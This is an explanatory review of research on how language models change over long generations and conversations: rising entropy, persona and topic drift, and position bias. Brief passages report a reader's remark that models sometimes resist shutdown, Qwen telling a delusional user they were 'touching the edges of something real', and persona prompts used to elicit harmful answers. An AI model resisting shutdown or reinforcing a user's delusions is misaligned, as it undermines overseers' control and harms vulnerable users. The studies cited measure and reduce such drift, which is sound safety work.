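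An example from Braverman and colleagues shows why no better general bound exists. In it, a model writes perfectly but has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of switching permanently to random words. Its log loss on human text is at most about 0.001 nats per token worse than a perfect model's, which would be very hard to notice. Yet 63 per cent of its runs will have switched to random words by step 1,000.

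The bound also limits only the size of the gap, so it is consistent with entropy either falling or rising. The evidence that entropy rises comes from the measurements.

Changing the decoding can correct much of the rise, so length alone doesn't determine how uncertain a model becomes. Braverman and colleagues adjusted an LSTM so that the probability of each candidate token also depended on how uncertain the model would be one step later. Fitting one extra parameter lowered the entropy of its long generations by almost 20 points on the perplexity scale, and they proved that such a correction doesn't worsen predictions of human text. Cao and colleagues prove that a fuller correction, which uses the entropy of all the text still to come, could remove the gap without raising log loss. It would need a separate trained predictor for every step and every candidate token, which makes it unusable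 as it stands. Ahmed and Singh offer a practical method that looks a limited number of steps ahead, and report that a language model acting as judge preferred its stories and summaries to those from common sampling rules.

### Whether larger models do better

The models of 2019 were small by later standards, and better prediction might have cured the problem. Cao and colleagues tested this on base models from four families:

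- Qwen2.5, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters
- Llama 3, in four sizes from 1 to 70 billion
- Llama 2, in three sizes from 7 to 70 billion
- Pythia, in five sizes from 410 million to 12 billion

Each model continued Wikipedia articles, stories from an online writing forum and solutions to programming problems. It received 128 tokens of the human text, plus any story prompt or problem statement. Each setting had 5,000 examples, with each sample limited to 1,024 tokens.

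In every model family, entropy per step rose as the text grew, while log loss on the human text stayed nearly flat. The researchers fitted a power law to this gap, the calibration error, in which the error is proportional to the model's size raised to an exponent. The exponent was around −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code, so a model ten times as large would have about 11 per cent less error on prose and half the error on code.

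Newer models improved somewhat faster with size. The exponent for prose was about 0 in Llama 2 and Pythia but −0.13 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and the exponent for code was −0.2 in the older pair and −0.35 in the newer pair. At −0.13, going from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest would nearly halve the error on prose. Cao and colleagues suspect that a late phase of pretraining on cleaner, less varied text caused the difference, but the developers of three of the four families have not published enough about their training for anyone to check this.

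To explain the slow improvement, the researchers built a simplified model of how a run goes wrong. It learns by counting tokens in a sample of $m$ tokens from a power-law distribution, where the $i$th most common token has a probability proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means that rare tokens make up less of the text. The model then generates tokens from what it has seen. If it ever produces a token that it saw only once in training, it derails, and from then on it writes from a distribution with much higher entropy. If the chance of derailing at each step is $q$ and derailing adds $C$ nats, the average entropy at step $t$ is approximately

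$$H_t\approx H_0+q\,t\,C,$$

as long as $qt$ is small. For example, if $q$ is 1 in 10,000 and $C$ is 5 nats, then by step 1,000 about 9.5 per cent of runs have derailed and the average entropy is up by almost 0.5 nats. The other 90.5 per cent of runs are unaffected, so a smooth rise in the average need not mean that every run is getting steadily worse.

More training data reduces $q$ because the model sees more tokens at least twice. But a larger sample also contains new rare tokens, so in this setting $q$ shrinks only in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For the code, $\alpha = 1.5$ gives an exponent of −0.33, and ten times the data cuts $q$ by more than half. For the stories, $\alpha = 1.114$ gives an exponent of −0.10, and the same increase cuts $q$ by about a fifth. At an exponent of −0.10, cutting the calibration error to a tenth would take $10^{10}$ times as much data. Olmo 3 was pretrained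 on 5.9 trillion tokens, so that increase would require $5.9 \times 10^{22}$ tokens.

The predictions come fairly close to the measured exponents, but this is weak evidence for the explanation because it rests on only three datasets, and code differs from prose in many ways besides its rare tokens. The Wikipedia text had an $\alpha$ of 0.918. At that value, the formula predicts that error grows slightly with more data, but its derivation assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires an $\alpha$ above 1. The theory also doesn't explain why newer families improve faster on the same test data. Cao and colleagues call for tests on more datasets. Direct measurements show that even models of 70 billion parameters become more uncertain as they write, and this finding doesn't depend on the theory.

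Average entropy can hide large differences between passages from the same model. Cao and colleagues grouped passages that Qwen2.5-14B wrote in the style of Wikipedia by their entropy. They judged the texts in the lowest group to be either repetitive or copied word for word from the training data. One was a numbered list of invented storms, and another, at 0.07 nats, described an episode of the television series *The Office*. Passages at around 2.5 nats read well. One at 5.0 nats listed drinks that included kiwi with "autoimmune syrups", and one at 7.6 nats was a jumble of letters and web code. So a base model can produce repetitive passages even under settings that raise its average entropy.

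### Opposite trends in the same model

Truncation can reverse the trend. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, had the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, write ten texts of 900 tokens from one prompt under each of several truncation rules. Some rules kept only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, and others were nucleus sampling with a total probability of $p$. They tracked surprise, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gave to each token picked. (The unit is the bit, about 0.69 nats.)

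With small values of $k$ or $p$, surprise fell and repetition increased as the text grew, which Basu and colleagues call the boredom trap. With large values, surprise rose and the text became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. Some intermediate values kept surprise roughly steady, as in the human continuation of the same prompt.

They also print 200-token samples from a prompt about the meeting of Claude Shannon and Alan Turing in 1943. At $p = 0.4$, one sample got stuck on a sentence about Turing's work on a cipher and averaged 1.5 bits of surprise. With no truncation, another moved on to the Birmingham City Police and an extradition to Bavaria and averaged 6.3 bits, compared with 5.3 for the human text. Both samples came from the same model and prompt and were the same length, so neither post-training nor the number of tokens can explain the difference.

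Basu and colleagues then adjusted $k$ after every token, based on how far that token's surprise was from a chosen target. Their method, mirostat, kept surprise near the target for all 900 tokens. A service that used such a rule could hide a model's tendency towards repetition or incoherence.

Temperature has a similar effect. *Mirostat* mainly varied $k$ and $p$, but it also changed the temperature in shorter runs and found the same relation between surprise and repetition. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) describes repeated phrases at low temperatures and strings of unrelated words at high ones, with a sharp change in the statistics of the text at a temperature of about 1. *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) cites a study by Bahamondes that puts a boundary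 at around 0.1, where GPT-2's output became deterministic. The studies use different statistics, so they may have measured different changes. It is unsafe to assume that a given temperature will produce loops, or incoherence, in every model.

*States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) reports that, in long runs at moderate temperatures, gibberish sometimes gives way to human-like text and then returns. This counts against the assumption in Cao, Valiant and Liang's simplified model that a derailed run never recovers. Measuring a run only at its end may also miss these changes.

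### What instruction tuning changes

Users of chat models rarely see this kind of collapse, even in long answers. To find out why, Cao and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They also ran the base models at temperatures of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

Lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised log loss on human text. Instruction tuning generally did the same, and in the largest models entropy ended up below log loss, meaning the models had become overconfident. The researchers treat the higher log loss as a loss of diversity, because a model that gives very little probability to some of the things people write can't cover the full range of human text. Part of the increase could reflect a change of style, since the tuned models had learned to write as assistants but were tested on continuing articles, stories and code.

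Llama 3 was an exception. Instruction tuning seemed to increase its calibration error, though the researchers suspect a fault in how their software split the text into tokens for these models. The effect of tuning also varied with model size, and this pattern differed between model families.

Lower entropy is not necessarily worse for readers. Basu and colleagues asked 43 people to rate 300-token passages generated at four levels of surprise from 2.5 to 5 bits. The passages at 3 bits were rated best for fluency, coherence and quality, and more than half the raters thought a human had written them. The human text in the Shannon example had a surprise of 5.3 bits, so readers may prefer text that is more predictable than what people write. If so, post-training on human preferences could lower entropy even without over-optimisation. The comparison by Cao and colleagues can't test this because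 it compares base models with finished chat models, without separating the effect of SFT from that of the stages that use preferences or rewards.

The same base model can loop at a low temperature and become incoherent at a temperature of 1, so a chat model can't be compared with a single base-model pattern. Instruction tuning usually lowers entropy, as a lower temperature does. A chat model sampled at a temperature of 1 may therefore behave more like its base model at a lower temperature than at 1. This is an inference from separate experiments. Cao and colleagues averaged their comparison over whole runs, so it doesn't show whether a tuned model's entropy rises or falls as it writes.

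A chat model should be compared with its base model at several temperatures, including one where their average entropies are close. Suppose that at temperature 1 the chat model becomes repetitive late in a session, while the base model becomes incoherent over the same length. The reward used to train the chat model could explain the difference, but if the base model also becomes repetitive at temperature 0.7, a general sharpening of the probabilities would explain it just as well.

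Even that match would be imperfect. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens more likely but doesn't change the ranking of tokens by probability. Post-training can change that ranking, for instance by making agreement more probable than correction. Two models with the same entropy can therefore differ in which replies are most probable.

At a temperature of 1 without truncation, average surprise equals entropy per step. Truncation lowers average surprise because the decoder never picks the least likely tokens. A surprise curve from a truncated chat session could therefore differ from an entropy curve from an untruncated base run even if the two models had identical probabilities.

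### Runs longer than a thousand tokens

The main measurements of rising entropy cover short texts. Braverman and colleagues measured at 700 words, Basu and colleagues stopped at 900 tokens, and Cao and colleagues stopped at 1,024. A session of 200 exchanges at 300 tokens each contains 60,000 tokens, almost 59 times as many as the longest of these texts.

Extending the trend to 60,000 tokens would be a mistake. In the derailment example, with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step and 5 extra nats after derailment, the straight-line formula would add 30 nats by that point, which is impossible because choosing at random from 50,000 tokens gives only 10.8. Under the exact formula, about 10 per cent of runs would have derailed by token 1,024 and 99.8 per cent by token 60,000, so the average would level off after rising by nearly 5 nats. Recoveries like those in *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase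 Transitions between them* would make the rise smaller.

User messages may also slow the accumulation of errors in a chat session, because the model did not write them. A base model writing alone for 60,000 tokens could therefore become far less coherent than a chat model in a session of that length, even if post-training had not made the chat model more stable.

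## Drift of topic and persona

A text that avoids loops and gibberish can still fail if its subject or apparent author changes for no good reason. Topic drift is a change in what the text is about. In the press release that Braverman and colleagues printed, the company changed its name and moved to another country, but the tone was still that of a press release. Persona drift is a change in the character or manner of the writing. For example, a conversation may begin with cautious advice and end in a declaration of devotion while concerning the same problem throughout.

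Many changes of topic or persona are justified. An article about a battle may turn to the general's later career, and a novel may switch narrators between chapters. In a conversation, the user often changes the subject, and a good assistant follows. A change is drift only if nothing in the text or the user's requests called for it, which is a matter of judgement. A program that only compared turn 200 with turn 1 would count every new question as drift. Measuring drift in stories would also require human continuations of the same openings for comparison, because good stories also move away from their openings.

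### Why a base model has no persona of its own

Pretraining text has millions of authors. To predict the next word of a web page, a base model has to use whatever the preceding text shows about its writer. It therefore continues a legal brief in one voice and a forum argument in another, neither of which is its default. The post *preface to simulacra and simulators* compares such models to simulators of markets or ecosystems, in which one starting point can lead to many possible futures.

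*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story completed by the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who is secretly after the same job. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to track what each character wants and knows. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can write in this way personas. They think post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, but otherwise changes little about how the model writes characters.

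A base model can produce a rudimentary assistant without post-training. Marks and colleagues cite 2021 work in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen helpful conversations at the start of the context and let the model continue. A baseline run could use the same method. The assistant persona would then depend entirely on the context, with no post-training to maintain it.

### How length can fix or loosen a persona

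One way to picture this is to treat the model's prediction as an average over possible authors $a$, weighted by how probable each author is given the text so far:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_a P(a\mid x_{\le t})\;p(x_{t+1}\mid a,\,x_{\le t}).$$

This is an idealisation, and a real network may not compute anything like this sum. But the idealisation shows why length can have opposite effects.

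Suppose a text has two possible authors, one careful and one careless, who are equally probable at the start. The careful author is 1.5 times as likely to write each ordinary sentence. After ten such sentences, the odds in favour of the careful author are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and after twenty they are over 3,300 to 1. More text from a consistent author therefore makes the persona steadier.

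Now suppose the model writes a slip, such as a factual error. The careful author would make one in every 1,000 sentences and the careless author one in every 20, so the slip is 50 times as likely to come from the careless author. If it comes after ten ordinary sentences, the odds in favor of the careful author drop to nearly even. After twenty, they drop only to about 66 to 1. On these assumptions, an early slip makes the model much more likely to continue as the careless author than a late one does.

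The result is different if the author can change partway through. Real documents contain quotations, replies and new speakers, so a good predictor has to allow for a switch. With a 1 per cent chance of switching between the two authors at each sentence, old evidence gradually loses relevance, and the odds in favour of the careful author level off at about 50 to 1, however long the text is. A single slip then cuts the probability of the careful author to about 40 per cent and raises the chance of another slip in the next sentence from about 0.2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

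Reading its own text need not, by itself, make a model drift towards carelessness. Suppose the author never changes within a text, and a perfect predictor starts by giving the careless author a 10 per cent chance. It would settle on that author in about 10 per cent of its runs, so the average probability of the careless author across runs would stay at 10 per cent. Steady drift in one direction needs another cause, such as sampling errors that the intended author would rarely make. A base model sampled at temperature 1 does seem to make such errors, since its uncertainty rises as it writes.

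It is unclear which of the two effects is stronger in a real base model over a long generation. The evidence on topic drift in long generated stories is thin. The study that measured rising uncertainty includes samples that lose their subject, but it does not report how often this happened. Entropy can't replace that count, because a story can change its setting or drop its main character at any level of entropy.

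### The assistant as an underspecified character

The blogger nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that the assistant is an odd character for a base model to predict. Most characters in the training data have a life beyond what the text shows. When developers first wrote dialogues for a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed for the training data to describe. The developers specified a few traits, such as helpfulness, and left most of the character blank. Later models could learn from text about earlier chatbots, which supplied some of the missing traits.

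In the discussion under *the void*, nostalgebraist adds that most of the noticeable qualities of current assistants either came from early human choices or arose as models filled in what nobody had specified. A reader objected that some developers now start from a much richer description, such as the written constitution Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The reader also noted that models sometimes resist being shut down, although the assistant character denies that it would. The character a model has learned may therefore differ from the one its developers described.

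If the essay is right, a chat model should be most changeable where its character is least specified. "Be helpful and honest" largely determines whether the model reveals that it is an AI, but not whether it has a favourite programming language, so the second answer can depend more on the context.

Post-training could still make the assistant much more likely than other characters at the start of a conversation. Suppose the initial odds in its favour are 1,000 to 1, and each exchange with a lonely user is 1.5 times as likely in a story about a devoted companion as in a record of an assistant at work. The odds would be roughly even after about 17 exchanges. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate one way a persona could be reliable in short conversations and fail in long ones, even if no reward in training encouraged the failure.

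### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues found a way to measure how far a chat model is from its usual assistant character. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their measure uses activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token.

They first drew up 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer really played the role, and the researchers discarded those that didn't. They averaged the activations from a middle layer over the remaining answers to get a vector $\bar h_r$ for each role $r$. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers, with no role assigned. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary vector and the average of the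 $R$ role vectors:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r.$$

Projecting the activations of any later reply onto $v$ gives a number that is high when the reply resembles the model's ordinary answers and low when it resembles role-play. As a check, the researchers found the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, this direction was close to $v$, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean the same direction.

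Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user to see how the number changes during a conversation. In each of four areas, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. In coding and writing help, the chat models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. In conversations that resembled therapy, and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, they moved well away from the assistant end. This happened with all three chat models and all three simulated users. Every area had the same turn limit, so the number of turns can't explain the difference.

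A simple statistical model using only the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. The same method explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. If persona drift were mainly the slow build-up of evidence for a new author, the earlier conversation should matter more. The result looks more like the case where authors can switch and recent text dominates. It doesn't rule out a build-up, though, because what users write also depends on the conversation so far.

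Messages that led to low values on the axis included disclosures of emotional distress, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests to write in a particular voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one. A model that adopts a requested voice is doing what the user asked, so a low value is not by itself a failure.

Persona drift makes failure more likely. The researchers replayed several conversations that had gone badly, using the same user messages, but stopped the activations from falling below a normal level on the axis. In one, Qwen had told a user worried about losing touch with reality that they were "touching the edges of something real". In the replay, it hedged and did not reinforce the delusion. On a larger set of prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit harmful answers, the same intervention cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without reducing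 scores on tests of ability.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in base models. They fed the Gemma chat model's role-play answers to its base model and found nearly identical main directions of variation in the two models. They then pushed the activations of the Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B base models along the axis from the corresponding chat models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" 400 times for each opening and strength of push. When pushed towards the assistant end, they wrote as therapists and consultants more often and as speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose less often.

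The axis therefore seems to exist largely before post-training, as a contrast between helpful professionals and other sorts of character, which makes it a promising tool for comparing a chat model with its base model. But these completions were at most 512 tokens long, and the researchers did not track a base model's position on the axis as its text grew. Someone could measure this with a plain-text version of one of the therapy conversations.

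### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with many working sessions. For *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from coding agents, which are programs that let a chat model read files, run commands and edit code, sometimes for hours. Their main comparison uses one session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps.

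At 12 points in the session, they copied the context, added an unrelated question, recorded the answer and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. A judge model that was not told which context each answer came from scored how closely the answer kept to an assistant's usual manner: 0 for drifted, 1 for partly assistant-like, 2 for mostly and 3 for fully. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

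The main results come from five questions about the model's relation to coding, such as which programming language it likes best. One model answered that it had no preference after filler, but chose Python after the coding session. The table covers some of the 23 models, which came from 10 organisations.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after coding session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
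| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | +0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3 points. Kimi K2.6 had the largest of these, at 1.00, but the team tested it at only one point in the session. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was trained to reason predicted the size of its gap. In tests of newer models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

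A small gap can mean that a model kept an assistant's manner in both contexts, as Llama 3.3 70B did, or that its score was already too low for the session to change much, as with Claude Opus 4.1, which scored below 1 in both. Yet Llama 3.3 70B is one of the models that Lu and colleagues saw drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. A model that stays steady through a long coding session can evidently still drift in a short emotional one.

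Across the 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly as the sessions went on. At the start of the main session, some models shifted almost at once, others after tens of steps and one hardly at all. The coding agents also compacted their contexts, replacing older material with a summary when space ran short. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, within the margin of 0.08 that the team had set in advance for no meaningful change. Summarising the conversation may therefore do little to refresh a model's manner.

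The pattern across questions fits the argument in *the void* rather well. Among six models that drifted, the average gap was 0.09 for questions such as "Who are you?", 0.42 for questions about preferences, and 0.63 for questions about the relationship with the user. The models still identified themselves correctly but more readily expressed opinions and feelings that nobody had specified. The gap was zero in nearly every model for arithmetic and geography questions, but these leave little room for a personal answer.

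These results are less reliable than one might expect from the number of models. When Ding and colleagues extended the test to all 57 sessions with Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.165 points according to their main judge, but its sign depended on the judge model. Averaged over two judges, the gap was indistinguishable from zero. The ranking of the most and least affected models was more stable.

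The gap may not depend on the model's particular history, because shuffled text from the real session and text from an unrelated session shifted the answers about as much as the session itself. Almost any real working text seems to have this effect. All 23 models also received a transcript that Claude had produced, so the main comparison shows how readily a model takes on another model's manner, not how each would drift over a session of its own.

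A stated liking for Python is not a failure in the way that bad advice to a suicidal user is, but there was a more practical problem. When asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, the four Claude models in the main comparison broke the instruction 18 to 53 percentage points more often after the coding session than after filler. Models from other developers mostly kept to the format, but several wrote much longer answers.

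### Personas that held in simulated meetings

Some personas stay consistent over a long simulation, or even become more distinct. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) fine-tuned three models on transcripts of appeal court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, and each model learned to speak as particular participants. The models were trained by imitation, with no reward for pleasing anyone. The simulated speakers then took turns until the meeting's allotted time ran out.

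The researchers measured persona drift by comparing the first and last tenths of each simulation. They calculated the share of a simulated speaker's utterances that one classifier accepted as real speech by that person, and the share that another classifier, choosing among all the speakers, attributed to the right one. In the table, a positive number means the speakers became more like the people they imitated. The untuned models had only written instructions and examples to work from. Both the tuned and untuned models used transcripts that label what each utterance does, such as proposing a motion.

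| Model | Version | Change in acceptance as the speaker | Change in correct attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Fine-tuned | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Untuned | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Fine-tuned | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Untuned | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Fine-tuned | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Untuned | +0.07 | −0.12 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved attribution for GPT-OSS and Qwen, but not for Llama. Without it, the speakers that GPT-OSS and Qwen simulated became harder to tell apart as the meeting went on. Acceptance rose in all the fine-tuned models, including versions trained without the labels, although Llama's rise was smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.08. Merrill and Srivastava count any change in either direction as inconsistency, but a speaker who becomes easier to recognise has hardly lost their persona.

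The rise may occur because a simulation opens with a generic prompt, but after a few rounds the context consists of characteristic speech, which gives the model more evidence of how the character talks. If so, the model's own output steadies it in the way that text by a consistent author does.

Although the meeting was long, the simulation kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of discussion in context. Errors could still carry over from one stretch to the next, so the result is evidence that such errors don't necessarily erode a persona. But the models never had to maintain a persona with 60,000 tokens of conversation in context. The untuned models also aren't a clean baseline. The paper calls them pretrained, but they were given system prompts, which are normally used with chat models.

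### Conditioning on earlier replies

A chat model is conditioning on its own behaviour when its earlier replies make similar ones more probable. Ko and Geiping mention two lines of work on this: Simhi and colleagues on models that become trapped by their conversation history, and Lehr and colleagues on models whose own outputs shift the attitudes they express. Huang and colleagues found that errors disappeared once filler replaced the earlier replies, which also suggests that models condition on their own behaviour.

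Lu and colleagues came close to a direct test for harmful behaviour. They gave Qwen 3 32B and the other models 275 roles and ten harmless questions, then followed each of the 2,750 resulting exchanges with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. The kind of role also mattered, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant but the demon complied more often. The role instruction remained in the context for the second request, so the correlation can't separate its effect from that of the model's own first answer.

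Other results suggest that a model can leave a persona quite easily. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker who deals in inside information, and it consistently gave unethical advice. After a run of ordinary questions about investing, its activations returned to the assistant range, and it refused a request for help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. Its earlier replies probably had not held it firmly in the role, since a few harmless questions were enough to bring it back.

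Ding and colleagues found something similar with a reminder of about 78 tokens, which stated that the model was an AI assistant without preferences of its own and included a short scripted exchange. On a subset of ten sessions, the reminder raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Exchanges in the same format about unit conversions or note headings raised it to about 2.0 and 1.9, so part of the effect came from having a tidy, recent example. The gain from the full reminder lasted for at least 100 further messages.

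The reminder included instructions for how to answer, which makes recovery easier than it would be in a conversation where the user keeps pushing the model out of character. To isolate the effect of earlier replies, an experimenter could keep every user message from a failed conversation, rewrite only the assistant's replies to stay in character, and generate the final reply again. Running both versions of the transcript through the base model too would show whether this kind of conditioning existed before post-training.

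## Weaker use of distant context

Ding and colleagues restored much of a chat model's usual manner with a short reminder, which suggests that instructions lose some of their effect as more text follows them. A base model could similarly make less use of earlier text, since the next token usually depends most on the text just before it.

To find out whether a model uses distant text, an experimenter has to intervene, by deleting, shuffling or moving the text and checking whether the model's predictions or answers change. For predictions, the benefit of everything beyond the latest $k$ tokens is

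$$B_k=L_{\text{last }k}-L_{\text{all}},$$

where $L_{\text{last }k}$ is the log loss on human text when the model sees only the latest $k$ tokens, and $L_{\text{all}}$ is the log loss when it sees everything. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, review earlier work of this kind. O'Connor and Andreas destroyed information in the context in many different ways, often with little effect on a model's predictions. Sun and colleagues found that a longer context improved the prediction of only a few tokens. Those few can matter a great deal, though. A detective story may need its first chapter only for the name on its last page.

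### Dropped, unretrieved and outweighed text

Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at turn 3, and the model recommends a peanut sauce at turn 150. The service may have dropped turn 3 when the session outgrew the context window. If turn 3 is still in the window, the model may have failed to retrieve the allergy. Or it may have retrieved the allergy but given more weight to the user's repeated requests for something with peanuts in the last ten messages.

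An experimenter can check the service's logs to see whether turn 3 was still in the context. It is harder to tell whether the model failed to retrieve the fact or retrieved it but gave more weight to other text. If the experimenter asks whether the user has any allergies, a correct answer shows that the model can retrieve the fact. But the question contains the word "allergies", which makes the fact easier to find than it was when the user wanted a recipe.

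*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues in which models played a character. When asked directly, the models still answered in line with the character, but their behaviour in open conversation moved away from it. The models could evidently still retrieve the character description, so the drift is unlikely to have happened because the description was dropped from the context.

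### Why pretraining could produce the effect

Nearby words settle most of what comes next, and there is a mathematical reason why distant text adds little on average. Liu and colleagues credit the result to Sharan and colleagues. Suppose that everything before some point in a text shares at most $I$ nats of information with everything after it. Each later token can draw on part of that information, but the parts can't add up to more than $I$. For an ideal predictor, and a text whose statistics stay the same throughout, it follows that

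$$B_k\le \frac{I}{k}.$$

If $I$ were 100 nats, text more than 1,000 tokens back could lower the log loss by at most 0.1 nats per token, and text more than 10,000 tokens back by at most 0.01. Real documents may not have a fixed limit on $I$, but pretraining minimises the average loss, so it does little to teach a model dependencies that help predict only a few tokens.

Recent text also tends to make distant text redundant. A model can tell from the current page of a French novel that the next word will be French, so it doesn't need page one. But if a chat's system prompt asks for replies in French and the user then writes twenty messages in English, the recent text suggests the wrong language. Pretraining data probably contains few documents in which an opening line governs later text that looks nothing like it.

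*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the problem to training that rarely shows a model that any position in a long context can matter. The researchers trained Mistral-7B further on questions whose answers depended on short segments of about 128 tokens inside contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. They report that this largely overcame the loss of information from the middle of the context, so the weakness can't be a fixed property of the network's design.

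### What the theory of position bias proves

The design does, however, contribute to position bias, the tendency to use text more or less depending on where it stands, whatever it says. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that stacking layers of attention favours early text. In a language model, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Suppose each of three tokens divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the third token draws a third of its content from each of them. But the second token has by then mixed in some of the first, so a second layer raises the first token's share to 61 per cent, and a third layer to 79 per cent. In a network made only of such layers, with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows.

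Position encodings, which tell the model how far apart two tokens are, push the other way. In one type, attention within a layer falls by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues showed that after $t$ layers the combined weight is greatest at a distance of about

$$x^*=\frac{t}{e^{m}-1}.$$

With $m = 0.1$ and 32 layers, the peak is about 300 tokens back. Doubling the number of layers moves it to about 600, while raising $m$ to 0.5 brings it to about 50. Rotary encoding, which Qwen models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

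Real models don't collapse onto their first token, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy open. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain it with residual connections, through which each layer adds to what a position already holds instead of replacing it. They describe the flow of information through layer $t$ as

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)},$$

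where $A^{(t)}$ is the mixing that attention does, $I$ is here the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight on attention. With $\lambda_t = 0.1$ in the three-token example, the third token after three layers draws 10 per cent of its content from the first token, 9 per cent from the second and 81 per cent from itself. The middle token now counts least, which is a miniature of the U-shaped curve that researchers often find in real models.

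Herasimchyk and colleagues then proved that, as the number of layers grows without limit, influence still collapses onto the first token if the sum of the weights $\lambda_t$ is infinite. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some influence. Any constant weight gives an infinite sum, so residual connections alone do not prevent collapse. The models they tested have 28 to 80 layers, too few for the limit to describe them.

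For these models, the researchers measured how much a small change to each input token would alter the probability of the predicted next token. They tested ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, mainly on texts of 256 tokens. The average distance between theory and measurement was 0.09 with residual connections and 0.62 without them, where 1 would mean that all the influence was at the wrong end of the text.

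None of this proves that a model will give a wrong answer when a fact is in the middle of its context, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that link to future work. Training data also matters. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to label an item by finding a matching one among eight labelled examples. With position encodings, accuracy was lowest for matches in the middle when the match had always been first or last in the training data, but this pattern did not appear when the match was equally likely to be in any position. Neither the proofs nor these experiments involve post-training, so a chat model could have a position bias even if no reward contributed to it.

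### Base and instruction-tuned models on the same task

Liu and colleagues made the best-known measurements of position bias in 2023. They took 2,655 real Google queries and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the annotated answer. They varied the position of that passage and counted how often the model's output contained a correct answer. With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 75.8 per cent of the time when the passage came first, 53.8 per cent when it came tenth and 63.2 per cent when it came last. It scored 56.1 per cent with no passages, which was better than when the passage came tenth.

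Instruction tuning might make models favor the start of the context, because SFT examples usually start with instructions. "Lost in the Middle" tests this by comparing MPT-30B, a base model, with its instruction-tuned version. Both did best when the answer was near either end of the context. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was nearly 10 percentage points in the base model and about 4 in the tuned one, which was also more accurate at every position.

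Liu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 models with 20 passages. The chat versions had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison includes training on a reward. At 13 billion parameters, the gap was 20 points in the base model and 10 in the chat model. At 70 billion, the two versions had similar curves, and at 7 billion, both mainly favoured the most recent passages. Post-training did not clearly widen the gap in any of these pairs and roughly halved it in two of them, so on this task the weakness comes from the base model.

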